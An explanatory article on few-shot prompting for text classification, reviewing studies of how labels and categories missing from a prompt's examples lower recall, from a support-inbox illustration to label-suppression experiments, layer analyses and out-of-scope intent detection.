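# Few-shot prompting and the categories its examples leave out

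## What a few-shot prompt is and what its examples can leave out

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given, called the prompt. A few-shot prompt contains a few examples of a task, each an input with its answer, followed by a new input for the model to answer. A zero-shot prompt has instructions but no examples. Companies use both kinds to sort mail, moderate posts and mark answers, because writing a prompt takes minutes, while training a dedicated classifier usually takes thousands of labelled items.

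The terms in this sense go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It illustrates the method with a prompt containing an instruction to translate English into French, a few pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and then "cheese" with nothing after it. Brown and colleagues typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples, as many as its input could hold. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout, so any adaptation lasts only as long as the prompt does. This is called in-context learning. A footnote in the paper says the term leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. The answer makes a good deal of difference to how much harm a missing example does.

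Strong models need the examples less than GPT-3 did. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples mostly raised GPT-5.2's classification scores by 1 to 3%, and often raised those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%. But on one task, sorting questions by type, the examples lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 4%.

### An inbox with three examples

Suppose a shop wants to sort its support mail, and somebody writes this prompt:

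```
Sort each customer message into a category.

You charged my card twice in March. → billing
The password reset link never arrives. → login
My parcel should have come last Tuesday. → delivery
Please delete all the personal data you hold on me. →
```

None of the three examples resembles the last message. The model's correct answer depends on how the shop runs its support desk, and the examples could be flawed in four ways.

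The shop may have a privacy team and a "privacy" label that nobody thought to give an example for. Billing, login and delivery are then shown categories, and privacy is a withheld category, meaning a label with no example.

Or suppose there is no privacy team, and the staff file deletion requests under "login", which they take to mean anything about a customer's account. The only login example is about a password, so a model that has seen only that example has little reason to file deletion requests there. A quick check of the prompt would miss this gap, because every label has an example. Most real labels are broad enough for this to happen. "Billing", for instance, probably covers refunds, tax receipts and expired gift cards as well as double charges.

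The message may also fit no category in the shop's scheme. It is then an out-of-scope input, and the right response is to decline to label it or pass it to a person. The prompt allows neither, since every example ends in one of three labels. The shop has to add another permitted answer, such as "none of these", and probably an example of its use, because more billing examples will not help.

The fourth omission is a criterion that the model was never told to check. Suppose a deletion request starts a legal deadline, so the shop wants every one flagged, whatever else the message is about. A customer writes, "You charged me twice, so refund me and erase my details." The model answers "billing", which is the correct topic, but the deletion request goes to the billing queue without a flag. Criteria like this are easy to miss because the people who labelled the data often applied them out of habit.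 *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) sorts by cause 34 test sets on which a model without task-specific training failed to match an earlier published method. One of the four causes is a labelling convention that the prompt never stated, and one sign of it is that accuracy recovers once the questions state the convention.

Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of input that a prompt's examples represent. The inbox prompt covers three of four labels if a privacy category exists. It covers a much smaller share of the kinds of message, and that share depends on how finely the kinds are divided. A prompt can cover every item on one list of categories but few on another.

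A withheld category can still appear in the instructions. If the first line read "Sort each message into billing, login, delivery or privacy", the model would have the category's name and would know roughly what it covers from training. With the line as it stands, the model would have to invent the label. Results from one case don't carry over to the other. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested four models on nine classification datasets. An instruction that listed the permitted labels did about as well as five randomly chosen examples, except with Llama 2, and adding examples to the list helped little. So naming a category, which takes only a few words, may provide much of the benefit of examples. But the random examples came from all the classes, so the comparison doesn't show whether naming a category is enough when the examples leave it out.

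### Counting what goes missing

Two fractions describe how well a classifier handles one category. Recall is the share of the category's true members that the classifier finds. Precision is the share of the items it assigns to the category that belong there. Take 1,000 messages, 30 of them deletion requests, and suppose that the instructions name "privacy" but no example shows it. The results might look like this:

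| Category | Messages that belong there | Messages put there | Of those, correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 400 | 399 | 399 | 99.8% | 100% |
| login | 300 | 327 | 300 | 100% | 91.7% |
| delivery | 270 | 270 | 270 | 100% | 100% |
| privacy | 30 | 4 | 3 | 10% | 75% |

The model labeled 972 of 1,000 messages correctly, an overall accuracy of 97.2%, but it missed nine in ten deletion requests. If it had never used the privacy label and had correctly labeled the one misplaced billing message, its accuracy would have been 97.0%, only 0.2 points lower. In general, missed messages from a category that makes up 3% of the traffic can lower overall accuracy by at most three points. The rarest categories are often the ones with a legal deadline or a safety risk attached.

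The lost messages also end up in other categories. Here 27 of them went to login, which lowered its precision to about 92%. Someone who looked only at the login queue would see some misplaced messages and no obvious cause.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, 2PR/(P+R), and stays low if either one is low. For privacy it is 0.18. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of every category with equal weight. In this table it is 0.78, a much better warning than 97.2%, but a single average doesn't show which category failed. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), models had to pick out a certain type of verb phrase after a one-shot prompt. Llama 3.1 8B found most of the true cases but did badly on both sets of negatives, apparently because it said "yes" too often. Qwen 2.5 erred in the opposite direction.

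In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort news articles into four topics and measured macro-F1. The study comes close to testing coverage by accident, because the instruction always named all four topics but a prompt with one, two or three examples has to leave at least one topic without any. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.907 with no examples to 0.635 with two, while Gemini Flash Lite rose from 0.886 to 0.922. The missing topics may not explain Llama 3.3's fall, because Llama 4 Scout scored 0.877 with no examples and 0.695 with either one or eight. Eight examples are enough for two per topic, so something other than coverage must have lowered that model's score. Separating the causes would take a prompt that withholds examples of one chosen category, and a measurement of that category's recall.

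### Random labels, and why coverage became a question

In ordinary machine learning, a category needs examples. A classifier trained only on billing, login and delivery mail cannot output "privacy". *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports an odd result that gives us reason to ask whether the same is true of few-shot prompts.

"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 examples, either with their correct labels or with labels drawn at random from the task's label set, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Prompts with random labels still did clearly better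 than prompts with no examples.

Min and colleagues then tested which parts of the examples affected performance. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated body of text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, as is usual, and by 0 to 2 points when it instead scored how probable the input was given each label. When the pairing was removed, so that the prompt contained only inputs or only labels, the model did about as well as it did with no examples, or worse. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports a similar result in detecting illicit advertising, where examples without their labels did worse than a zero-shot prompt.

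Later work has narrowed the claim about random labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) looked at datasets one by one and found a hate-speech set on which the model GPT-J scored about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Entirely wrong labels are a harsher test than random ones, but the result shows that an average across datasets can hide large effects. The effect of labels also depends on model size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), flipping every label in the examples cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it largely followed the flipped labels, while the accuracy of small models barely changed. The original finding holds best for smaller models and short prompts.

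The findings that hold up leave open whether a prompt's examples need to cover every category. If the model learned the link between inputs and labels in training, it may apply that link to privacy requests even without an example. But the label set and the range of inputs did matter, and a prompt with a missing category gets both wrong. The experiment can't settle the question because Min and colleagues scrambled the labels but never tested a prompt with one label removed and the others left in place. The random labels came from the full label set, and 16 draws from a short list will nearly always include every label on it.

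### Two expectations

One view is that gaps do little harm, because the examples identify a task the model already knows. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a line of research that treats examples as evidence about an underlying task. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition and distinguish it from task learning, in which the model learns a new link between inputs and labels. Recognition did not require a large model. With eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, at 350 million parameters, beat chance by about ten points. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found something similar in a newer model. Eight correct examples raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over eight datasets from 69.5% to 79.3%, yet on one set of film reviews about 90% of its answers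 matched those it gave without examples. On this view, the three inbox examples establish that the job is sorting support mail, and the model can work out the rest, including where a deletion request goes.

The opposite expectation is that the examples set the limits of the allowed answers. Liu (2026) puts this most bluntly in *In-Context Fixation*, which concludes from experiments that omitted the correct label that models treat the shown labels as "an exhaustive answer vocabulary". If that is right, the model will file the deletion request under login or billing even when it is capable of classifying it correctly, and a gap in the examples does a great deal of harm.

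These positions are closer than they look. Examples that give evidence about a task also give evidence about which answers are allowed. Three examples with three labels fit "sort the support mail" and "choose among billing, login and delivery" equally well, and a sensible temp might settle on the second, narrower reading. Much then depends on whether anything else in the prompt, such as a list of labels, points to the wider one.

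Current models can also learn a new task from the examples, beyond recognizing one they learned in training. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra navigated invented maps whose places were named after fruit, and its accuracy passed 80% with 32 examples. Pan and colleagues likewise found that task learning improves with larger models and more examples. When a model learns a task from examples, it may not learn what they leave out, which probably matters more for some omissions than for others. A model has probably learned in training what a privacy request is, but it has no information that this particular shop files such requests under "login". The first expectation could therefore hold when the examples omit a label, yet fail when they show a label but omit some of the cases it covers.

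## An experiment that leaves the right answer out of the examples

Liu tested the claim that examples limit the allowed answers by writing prompts in which the correct answer never appeared as a label. In the main task, which was easy, each example described an animal and named it, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". After eight examples, the model had to name one more animal from its description. As far as the published formats show, the prompts had no instruction or list of labels, so a label missing from the examples appeared nowhere in the prompt. Three other tasks worked the same way, with the labels positive and negative, hot and cold, and big and small. The six models had between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters, and all were base models, which are trained only to continue text.

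### Eight examples with one label

In the harshest condition, all eight examples were labeled "cat" and every test item described a dog. Liu counted an answer as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat". Five of the six models scored 0% or 1%, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 12%. When the labels were balanced, the same models scored between 51% and 86%. Liu ran the other three tasks on three of the models, and every score was below 15% when all the examples had the same label.

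Some of these drops start from a weak baseline. Three of the models scored only 51% to 56% with balanced examples, which is about chance, and their results varied widely with the examples drawn. Yet Liu reports 90% to 100% for Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B with no examples, so even eight balanced examples probably hurt the smallest models' performance. Qwen3-8B gives the clearest comparison because it scored 86% with balanced labels and 0% with a single label.

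Liu also varied how many of the eight examples were labeled "cat". Qwen3-8B scored 42% on the dog items with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" labels. Liu treats the drop as a threshold. One would expect it at that point if coverage matters, because the eighth "cat" label removes "dog" from the examples, while the earlier ones only change the proportions.

The one "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, just before the test item, but had no effect when it came first. Liu therefore suggests ending any few-shot prompt with a correctly labeled example that differs from the rest. That advice needs a further check, because Liu's scoring doesn't rule out that the model simply repeated the last label. A model that did so would also get 100% on dog items while calling every cat a dog.

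The advice may not carry over to other models either. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They found about two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that make the model less likely to choose the label it saw most recently. Reordering twelve examples did not change these models' average result, but it considerably shifted the balance between the two labels on half of the prompts.

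### Four animals, three labels

A prompt with eight "cat" labels leaves out "dog", but a sensible reader might also conclude from it that the answer is always "cat". Few real prompts use only one label. The inbox prompt had three different labels and a fourth kind of message, and Liu's most useful experiment has the same structure. The labels were dog, cat, bird and fish, but the eight examples used only cat, bird and fish, while the test items described dogs. Liu ran 20 items with ten draws of examples on each of three models.

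| Labels in the examples | Accuracy: Pythia-1B | Accuracy: Llama-3.2-1B | Accuracy: Qwen3-8B | Probability of "dog": Pythia-1B | Probability of "dog": Llama-3.2-1B | Probability of "dog": Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no examples | 80% | 95% | over 80% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| all four, balanced | 78% | 78% | 92% | 32.7% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| cat, bird and fish only | 1% | 44% | 46% | 3.5% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
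| cat only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Leaving "dog" out of the examples lowered accuracy by 34 points for Llama, 46 for Qwen and 77 for Pythia, compared with balanced examples. Pythia ended far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Llama and Qwen kept about half of their correct answers, even though the word "dog" appeared nowhere in the examples.

The loss looks worse when compared with the results without examples. Llama recognised 95% of the dogs with no examples and 44% with eight examples of other animals. Balanced examples raised Qwen's score only modestly and lowered the other two models' scores. On this task, a prompt writer who left dogs out of the examples would have done better to give no examples.

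But the probability of "dog" moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. Llama gave "dog" a probability of 0.2% without examples and 34.5% after eight examples that left "dog" out. The two measures can move in opposite directions because accuracy here must mean that "dog" was more probable than the other three labels, however small all four probabilities were. When a base model is given only "barks, fetches sticks:", nothing indicates that a single animal name comes next. The model spreads its probability over many kinds of continuation, and "dog" is the most probable of the four labels with only a tiny share. Examples of cats, birds and fish establish that an animal name comes next, which raises the probability of "dog" but raises the probabilities of the three shown names more.

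Another of Liu's experiments supports this reading by showing how strongly examples fix the form of an answer. When the labels were two-word phrases such as "very positive", the probability that the answer began with "very" rose from below 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. When the label was just "positive", that probability stayed near 0.01%.

Whether examples that omit a category are worse than no examples depends on how the prompt's owner gets a label from the model. If a program compares the probabilities of the four permitted labels, the accuracy figures apply, and the incomplete examples do harm. If the program instead takes whatever word the model writes, incomplete examples may be an improvement even for the category they omit, because a base model without examples will rarely write a usable label.

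Liu withheld only "dog", one of the most familiar animal names in English, and the results could be quite different for a rarer or vaguer category.

### Do the shown labels form an exhaustive list?

If the shown labels were an exhaustive list, as Liu concludes, "dog" would have almost no chance. Pythia's 1% is close to that, but Llama's 44% and Qwen's 46% are better described as suppression, where the missing label becomes less likely but remains available.

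In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 Large on 16 examples after removing every example of one label. Unlike few-shot prompting, this training adjusted some or all of the model's parameters or a short learned prefix. All the models that predicted a label from an input lost the ability to produce the missing label. On datasets with two labels, they scored almost exactly 50% because they gave every item the remaining label. Without training, a well-calibrated version of the same model had scored 80% on one of these datasets, a collection of film reviews.

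The 2021 experiments also included the reverse method, which scores how probable the input is given each label. It still scored 85.5% on the film reviews when trained with one label missing. The model used the label only as a condition, so it never had to produce a word that its training had left out.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide an independent test of the exhaustive-list claim in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*. They put the examples in the prompt and used ordinary datasets of film reviews, financial news, news topics and subjective or objective sentences. For each test item they drew eight examples, none of which had the correct label. They scored more strictly than Liu, accepting an answer only if it was the most probable word in the model's whole vocabulary. Llama 3-8B averaged 77.6% with randomly drawn examples, 21.7% when the correct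 label was missing, and 7.7% with no examples. As one would expect from the "dog" probabilities, incomplete examples do much worse than complete ones but, when the model may write any word, usually better than none.

Scores varied widely around the averages. With the correct label missing from the examples, Llama 3-8B scored 53% on one set of film reviews, 34% on sorting news into four topics and 0% on subjectivity. On the financial news it scored 9.6%, compared with 27.3% when it was given no examples.

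Three of the six datasets have only two labels, so removing the correct one leaves eight examples with the same wrong label. This is also Liu's harshest condition, but the results here are milder. Llama-3.2-1B fell to 0% on Liu's sentiment task, while in the experiments by Cho and colleagues it still produced the missing label for 15% of the items in one set of film reviews and 45% in another. This may be partly because their template put the word "sentiment" before every label. The phrase "sentiment: negative" probably appeared often enough in the training data for the model to produce it even after eight examples of "sentiment: positive". "Subjective" and "objective" are less obvious answers, and on the dataset that uses them the model scored 0% both with the incomplete examples and with none.

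Liu's main argument for an exhaustive list comes from tests with nonsense labels. When all eight examples carried the label "foo", the models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", those five words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu takes the low probability of "dog" as proof that the model had excluded the sensible answer.

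That figure alone can't show suppression. In the four-way test, the models gave "dog" at most 0.2% even with no examples, so there was hardly anything to suppress. It is also unclear why "dog" would be the correct answer in a prompt where every other animal is a "vex" or a "nit". But the examples with nonsense labels did fail to raise the probability of "dog" the way examples with animal names had. And between 33% and 58% of the probability went to words that no example contained, which wouldn't happen if the models treated the labels in the examples as an exhaustive list.

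### What happens between the layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to an internal state, and the state after the last layer determines the next word. Liu used two standard techniques to find where in this stack the correct answer gets lost.

The logit lens converts the internal state at a middle layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Liu applied it to the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B on the two-way dog and cat task. From the ninth to the eleventh layer, "dog" beat "cat" on nearly 100% of the dog items, both with balanced examples and with eight "cat" labels. With eight "cat" labels, the upper layers then changed the answer, and that share had dropped to 0% by layer 14. Liu calls this pattern encode-then-override, meaning that the model computes the correct answer and then replaces it.

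The upper layers also lowered the score with balanced prompts, from about 100% to 49%. In this model, then, these layers override the middle layers' answer even when the examples show both labels, and they do so completely when the labels are one-sided. The 100% may not show that the middle layers recognized dogs. If the items were all dogs, as in Liu's other measurements, middle layers that always favored the word "dog" would produce the same score. Applying the lens to descriptions of cats would settle this.

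Activation patching tests causes more directly. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that end with the same question, one with eight "cat" labels and one with balanced labels. During the all-cat run, the experimenter replaces one layer's attention output with that layer's attention output from the balanced run. If the probability of "dog" rises, that layer's attention contributes to the effect.

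In Pythia-1B, Liu patched three of the 16 layers at the final position of the prompt. The average probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, compared with 44.3% for the balanced prompt. Across all 560 possible sets of three layers, patching recovered an average of 18% of the gap between the two prompts, and only one set did better than the three Liu chose. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was spread across more layers, and Liu had to patch five to recover 89% of the gap.

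Patching single heads gave a similar result for Pythia, where four of the 128 attention heads were enough to recover 88% of the gap. But switching off the heads that pushed hardest towards "cat" didn't bring "dog" back, and it also made the model worse with balanced examples. These heads seem to promote whatever labels the examples contain, so there is no separate faulty part to remove.

The patching result doesn't establish whether the model had worked out the answer itself in its middle layers. The balanced prompt contains "dog" as a label, so the transplanted activations may have carried that label over from its examples, which would raise the probability of "dog" either way. Liu patched the all-cat prompt but not the four-way prompt, which leaves out one of several labels.

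Gao and Gao's account helps to explain why a model can still give a label that its examples leave out. They found that the model uses the labels in the examples as a kind of lookup table. At each label's position, it stores the label together with the class of the input before it. When the new input arrives, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. Their tests also showed that the model can correctly retrieve a label that appears only once, as long as other labels repeat. This fits Liu's finding that a single "dog" example can be enough.

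A withheld label has no entry in such a table, so the lookup can't return it. But when labels are real words, their meaning also affects the answer. Gao and Gao gave the models examples labeled "animal" and "food", then the same examples with the labels swapped. Support that stayed with the examples after the swap came from the lookup, while support that stayed with the words came from their meaning. The two were about equal, each enough to make one label roughly ten to twenty times as likely as the other. The support from meaning ran mostly through components other than those used for the lookup. It is natural to infer that a withheld label such as "dog" would still have support from its meaning but none from the lookup, though Gao and Gao always showed both labels and so didn't test this.

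Cho and colleagues found more direct evidence of a separate route. They identified heads that remove information irrelevant to the task from the new input, and switched them off. When the examples lacked the correct label, Llama 3-8B's accuracy fell from 21.7% to 7.5%, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 18.9%. When the examples included the correct label, accuracy fell much less, from 80.5% to 75.1%. These heads rarely coincided with the ones that copy labels.

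They also found that the model stripped away more information when a label was missing. They infer that examples with fewer labels specify a narrower task, and a sensible temp might read the inbox prompt the same way.

### The dispute with the Bayesian account

That temp can also be described as a reasoner weighing evidence, and whether language models do something similar is the theoretical question behind Liu's paper. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that they do. During training, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading in order to predict the next word. Given a prompt with examples, it does the same thing and infers a hidden concept that the examples share. Its answer is then an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

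```
p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of
                     p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

With more examples, the weight shifts to the concept that explains them best. Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the predictions then become as good as possible. In their opening illustration, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and continues "Marie Curie was". The two examples clearly don't limit the answer to German or Indian, and GPT-3's most probable answer was "Polish", which neither example contains.

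Liu argues that the new results are inconsistent with this account, at least for the nonsense labels. Five different nonsense words correspond to no sensible concept, so a Bayesian reasoner should treat them as uninformative and default to "dog". This argument holds only if the reasoner has no concept such as "animals with made-up names". A model trained on a large part of the internet has surely seen invented vocabularies, puzzles and placeholder words, and "foo" and "bar" are standard placeholders in programming. A Bayesian reasoner with that concept would predict another made-up word.

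A small calculation shows that the results with real labels fit the account better than one might expect. Suppose the model assigns probabilities to two readings of the four-way prompt. In the broad reading, the writer uses four labels, and each example is equally likely to show any of them. In the narrow reading, the writer uses only cat, bird and fish, and wants one of these for whatever comes next. Eight examples without a "dog" are then about one tenth as likely under the broad reading as under the narrow one, since (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.1. If the model initially gave the broad reading ten times the probability of the narrow one, the two are now about equally likely, and "dog" gets a probability of about 50%.

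In the two-way task, eight "cat" labels are (1/2)⁸, or 1/256, as likely under "cat or dog" as under "always cat". From the same starting odds, "dog" ends up with less than 4%. A missing label among several others should therefore do much less damage than a unanimous set, and in Llama and Qwen it did. A single "dog" example rules out "always cat", so a Bayesian would also predict a sharp change between seven and eight "cat" labels. The starting odds are invented, and Pythia would need very different ones.

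*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) offers a related explanation for sudden jumps, in which the model selects the single best hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. Liu also allows that the jump could be a Bayesian model reaching the point where it commits to a hypothesis.

The calculation fails in other cases, and those failures are better evidence against a simple Bayesian reading than the nonsense labels are. One "dog" example among eight rules out "always cat", so it should bring accuracy on the dog items back to nearly 100%, but Qwen3-8B reached only 42%. The order of the examples shouldn't matter if each is an independent piece of evidence, yet moving one example from first to last place raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Xie and colleagues saw some sensitivity to order in small models that they trained on artificial data, so models depart from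 the Bayesian ideal even in the setting they designed.

Liu's other objection is that no Bayesian calculation works out the correct answer and then discards it. But the Bayesian account describes the final probabilities, not how the layers arrive at them. A network could work out the answer under the broad reading first and reduce its weight later. Liu accepts part of this, and says that the paper does not contest Bayesian descriptions of the final probabilities. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still defends Bayesian inference as a framework that unifies and predicts how in-context learning behaves.

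For a prompt writer, the dispute matters less than an assumption in Xie and colleagues' original proof, which is that the examples and the new input come from the same source. A writer who forgets a category breaks that assumption, so the proof no longer guarantees that more examples will help. Eighty examples without a dog would only give the model stronger evidence that dogs are not wanted.

### Instruction-tuned models and named labels

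Liu's main results come from base models, while most people use models trained further to follow instructions. Liu tried two of these on the one-label prompts. Without the chat formatting they were trained on, they scored 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced examples. With it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with one label than with balanced examples, which Liu cannot fully explain. When Cho and colleagues left out the correct label, the base version of Qwen 2.5-3B averaged 23.5% and the instruction-tuned version 48.7%. Neither paper tested a large model, and Liu's evidence at 8 billion parameters comes from a single model.

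In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested models under conditions closer to ordinary use. They used five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, with chat formatting and the permitted labels listed in the prompt. Their hardest task, from the MNLI dataset, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A prompt with one example therefore listed all three labels but illustrated only one.

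With one example, Phi-4-mini put nearly everything into a single class, and this collapse persisted with up to five examples. A missing label can't be the whole cause, because the collapse also happened with the three-example prompt, which showed each label once. The model's macro-F1 rose from 0.51 with no examples to 0.81 with fifteen. The collapse didn't occur on QNLI, a two-label dataset.

For Mistral 7B, the label of the single example made no statistically significant difference on any of the three datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, one example of a sentence that follows from another raised macro-F1 on MNLI from 0.63 to 0.69, its best result with any number of examples, even though the other two labels had no example. The share of its answers that would have to change label to match the true proportions fell from about 14% to less than 1%. When the single example showed the "neutral" label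 instead, that share was 30%.

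## Customer requests that fit none of the intents shown

In Liu's test, the right answer for the dogs was "dog", a category the examples had left out. Many customer requests belong to no category at all. Chatbots and support desks sort requests by intent, meaning what the customer wants done, and intent recognition means picking that intent from a fixed list. Each intent usually triggers an action, such as sending a stock reply or opening a refund form, so a program that fails to reject an out-of-scope request, one that fits no intent on the list, will take the wrong action. For that reason, the method in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) checks for such requests before it sorts anything.

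No prompt can list every out-of-scope request in advance. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) describes the range of such requests as infinitely large. A shop that adds a fourth label for privacy will still hear from job applicants, journalists and people who meant to write to a different shop. A prompt can at most allow an answer such as "unknown" and get the model to use it at the right times.

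### Two ways of asking

Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) tested different wordings of that offer in *Prompting for the Unknown*. They used three public collections of short requests: BANKING77 (77 banking intents), CLINC150 (150 intents) and HWU64 (64 intents). For each run, they randomly chose between 0% and 60% of the intents to be unknown and left them out of the training examples. The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

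For each new request, a search program picked the five most similar known requests as the prompt's examples. If the intent of "My card is due to expire soon", a request from BANKING77, is known, the prompt will probably contain other requests about expiring cards, with the correct label. If the intent is unknown, the prompt contains the most similar remaining requests, perhaps about lost cards or cards that never arrived. An unknown request therefore tends to come with several plausible wrong labels. The published templates don't list the intents, so each prompt shows at most five of them.

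In the indirect prompt, Grote and colleagues asked the model which class the request belonged to and added, "If unsure, answer unknown." In the direct prompt, they asked whether the request was an outlier that differed in its intent, and they labeled the examples "inlier" instead of giving their intents. The direct prompt only detects unknown requests, so a second prompt has to sort the rest. They tried both prompts with and without five random examples of unknown requests, labeled "unknown" or "outlier". In all the prompts, they told the model to reason step by step before answering.

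Grote and colleagues compared the four prompts with 20% of the intents unknown, running each prompt 60 times. The direct question without examples of unknown requests had the highest recall and F1 but the lowest precision. The indirect prompt flagged fewer requests, but a larger share of those it flagged were in fact unknown. They suggest that a question about outliers makes the model search for whatever is different about a request, which turns up more true outliers and more false ones.

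The paper is inconsistent on whether examples of unknown requests help the direct question. According to the last sentence of its results on prompting, they improve recall and F1 but lower precision. A few lines earlier, the paper reports that the direct question without them has the highest recall and F1 of any prompt. Its figure supports the earlier statement. For each pair of prompts, the figure gives a correlation that reaches 1 or −1 when the same prompt scores higher in every paired run. If the prompts are read in the order shown on the axis, the values for the direct question with and without these examples are 1.00 for precision and −1.00 for both recall and F1. The examples therefore raised precision and lowered recall in practically every run. With them, the direct question found no more unknown requests than the indirect prompt did. In the indirect prompt, the same kind of example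 slightly improved all three measures.

The direct prompt produced the most "outlier" answers of the four, which is surprising after Liu's result. It had no examples of unknown requests, so every label in it was "inlier", much like the eight "cat" labels that eliminated "dog" in Liu's experiment. This may be because its question mentions the outlier, whereas "dog" appeared nowhere in Liu's prompts. However, the models here were also mostly larger than Liu's and reasoned before they answered.

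### The gap between known and unknown requests

Grote and colleagues then compared the four models with three conventional classifiers trained on a few examples per intent. The models got the indirect prompt without examples of unknown requests. The classifiers answered "unknown" whenever their confidence fell below a tuned threshold. The paper gives the results as majority votes of each group:

| Requests | Both votes right | Only the language models right | Only the classifiers right | Both votes wrong |
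|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known intents | 84.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Unknown intents | 19.4% | 22.6% | 18.6% | 39.4% |

Adding the columns shows that the language models' vote was right on 92.9% of known requests and 42.0% of unknown ones. The unknown intents were chosen at random, so the 51-point gap can't come from the unknown requests being harder to understand. Every prompt also allowed the answer "unknown", so the models had a correct answer available for those requests.

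The gap doesn't measure how much harm the examples did, because there was no prompt without examples to compare with. The tasks also differ. With a known request, the model has to find the best match among the examples, while with an unknown one it has to judge that the best match isn't good enough. The combined vote of the conventional classifiers, which read no prompt, was right on 86.3% of known requests but only 38.0% of unknown ones. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to affect any system that learns categories only from their members.

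The two groups often missed different requests. At least one group's vote was right on 60.6% of the unknown requests, so a company could catch that many by having a person handle every message that either vote labeled unknown. At most 15.4% of known requests would go to a person by mistake, because both votes were right on the other 84.6%. Grote and colleagues recommend combinations like this but didn't test one, and running seven models on each message would be expensive.

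### More labels, broader labels and more examples

Researchers had seen this weakness in earlier models. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a list of 5 to 40 intents and told it to answer "unknown" if none applied. They varied the number of examples per listed intent from zero to five. The unknown requests came from 20 other intents, and the prompt included no examples of them.

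| Intents listed | Unknown found: no examples | Unknown found: 1 per intent | Unknown found: 3 per intent | Unknown found: 5 per intent | Known right: no examples | Known right: 5 per intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 89% | 83% | 89% | 96% | 90% |
| 10 | 52% | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| 20 | 49% | 62% | 71% | 66% | 75% | 88% |
| 30 | 31% | 54% | 53% | 48% | 74% | 92% |
| 40 | 32% | 46% | 41% | 33% | 67% | 87% |

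One example per intent improved the model's detection of unknown requests at every list length, by 14 to 25 points. The examples covered only the known intents, so incomplete examples were better than none here. They probably showed the limits of each label more clearly than its name did.

With 40 intents, further examples undid that gain. Recall on unknown requests fell from 46% with one example per intent to 33% with five, while accuracy on known requests rose from 77% to 87%. Overall accuracy rose from 66% to 69%, so anyone judging by that figure alone would have kept adding examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples acted as noise. Prompt length is another possible cause, since five examples per intent made 200 in total, and the same model sometimes overlooked instructions in long prompts.

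A stronger model was barely better at finding unknown requests. With 20 intents and no examples, GPT-4 found 49.5% of them and ChatGPT found 48.5%, although GPT-4 classified 87.5% of known requests correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 74.8%.

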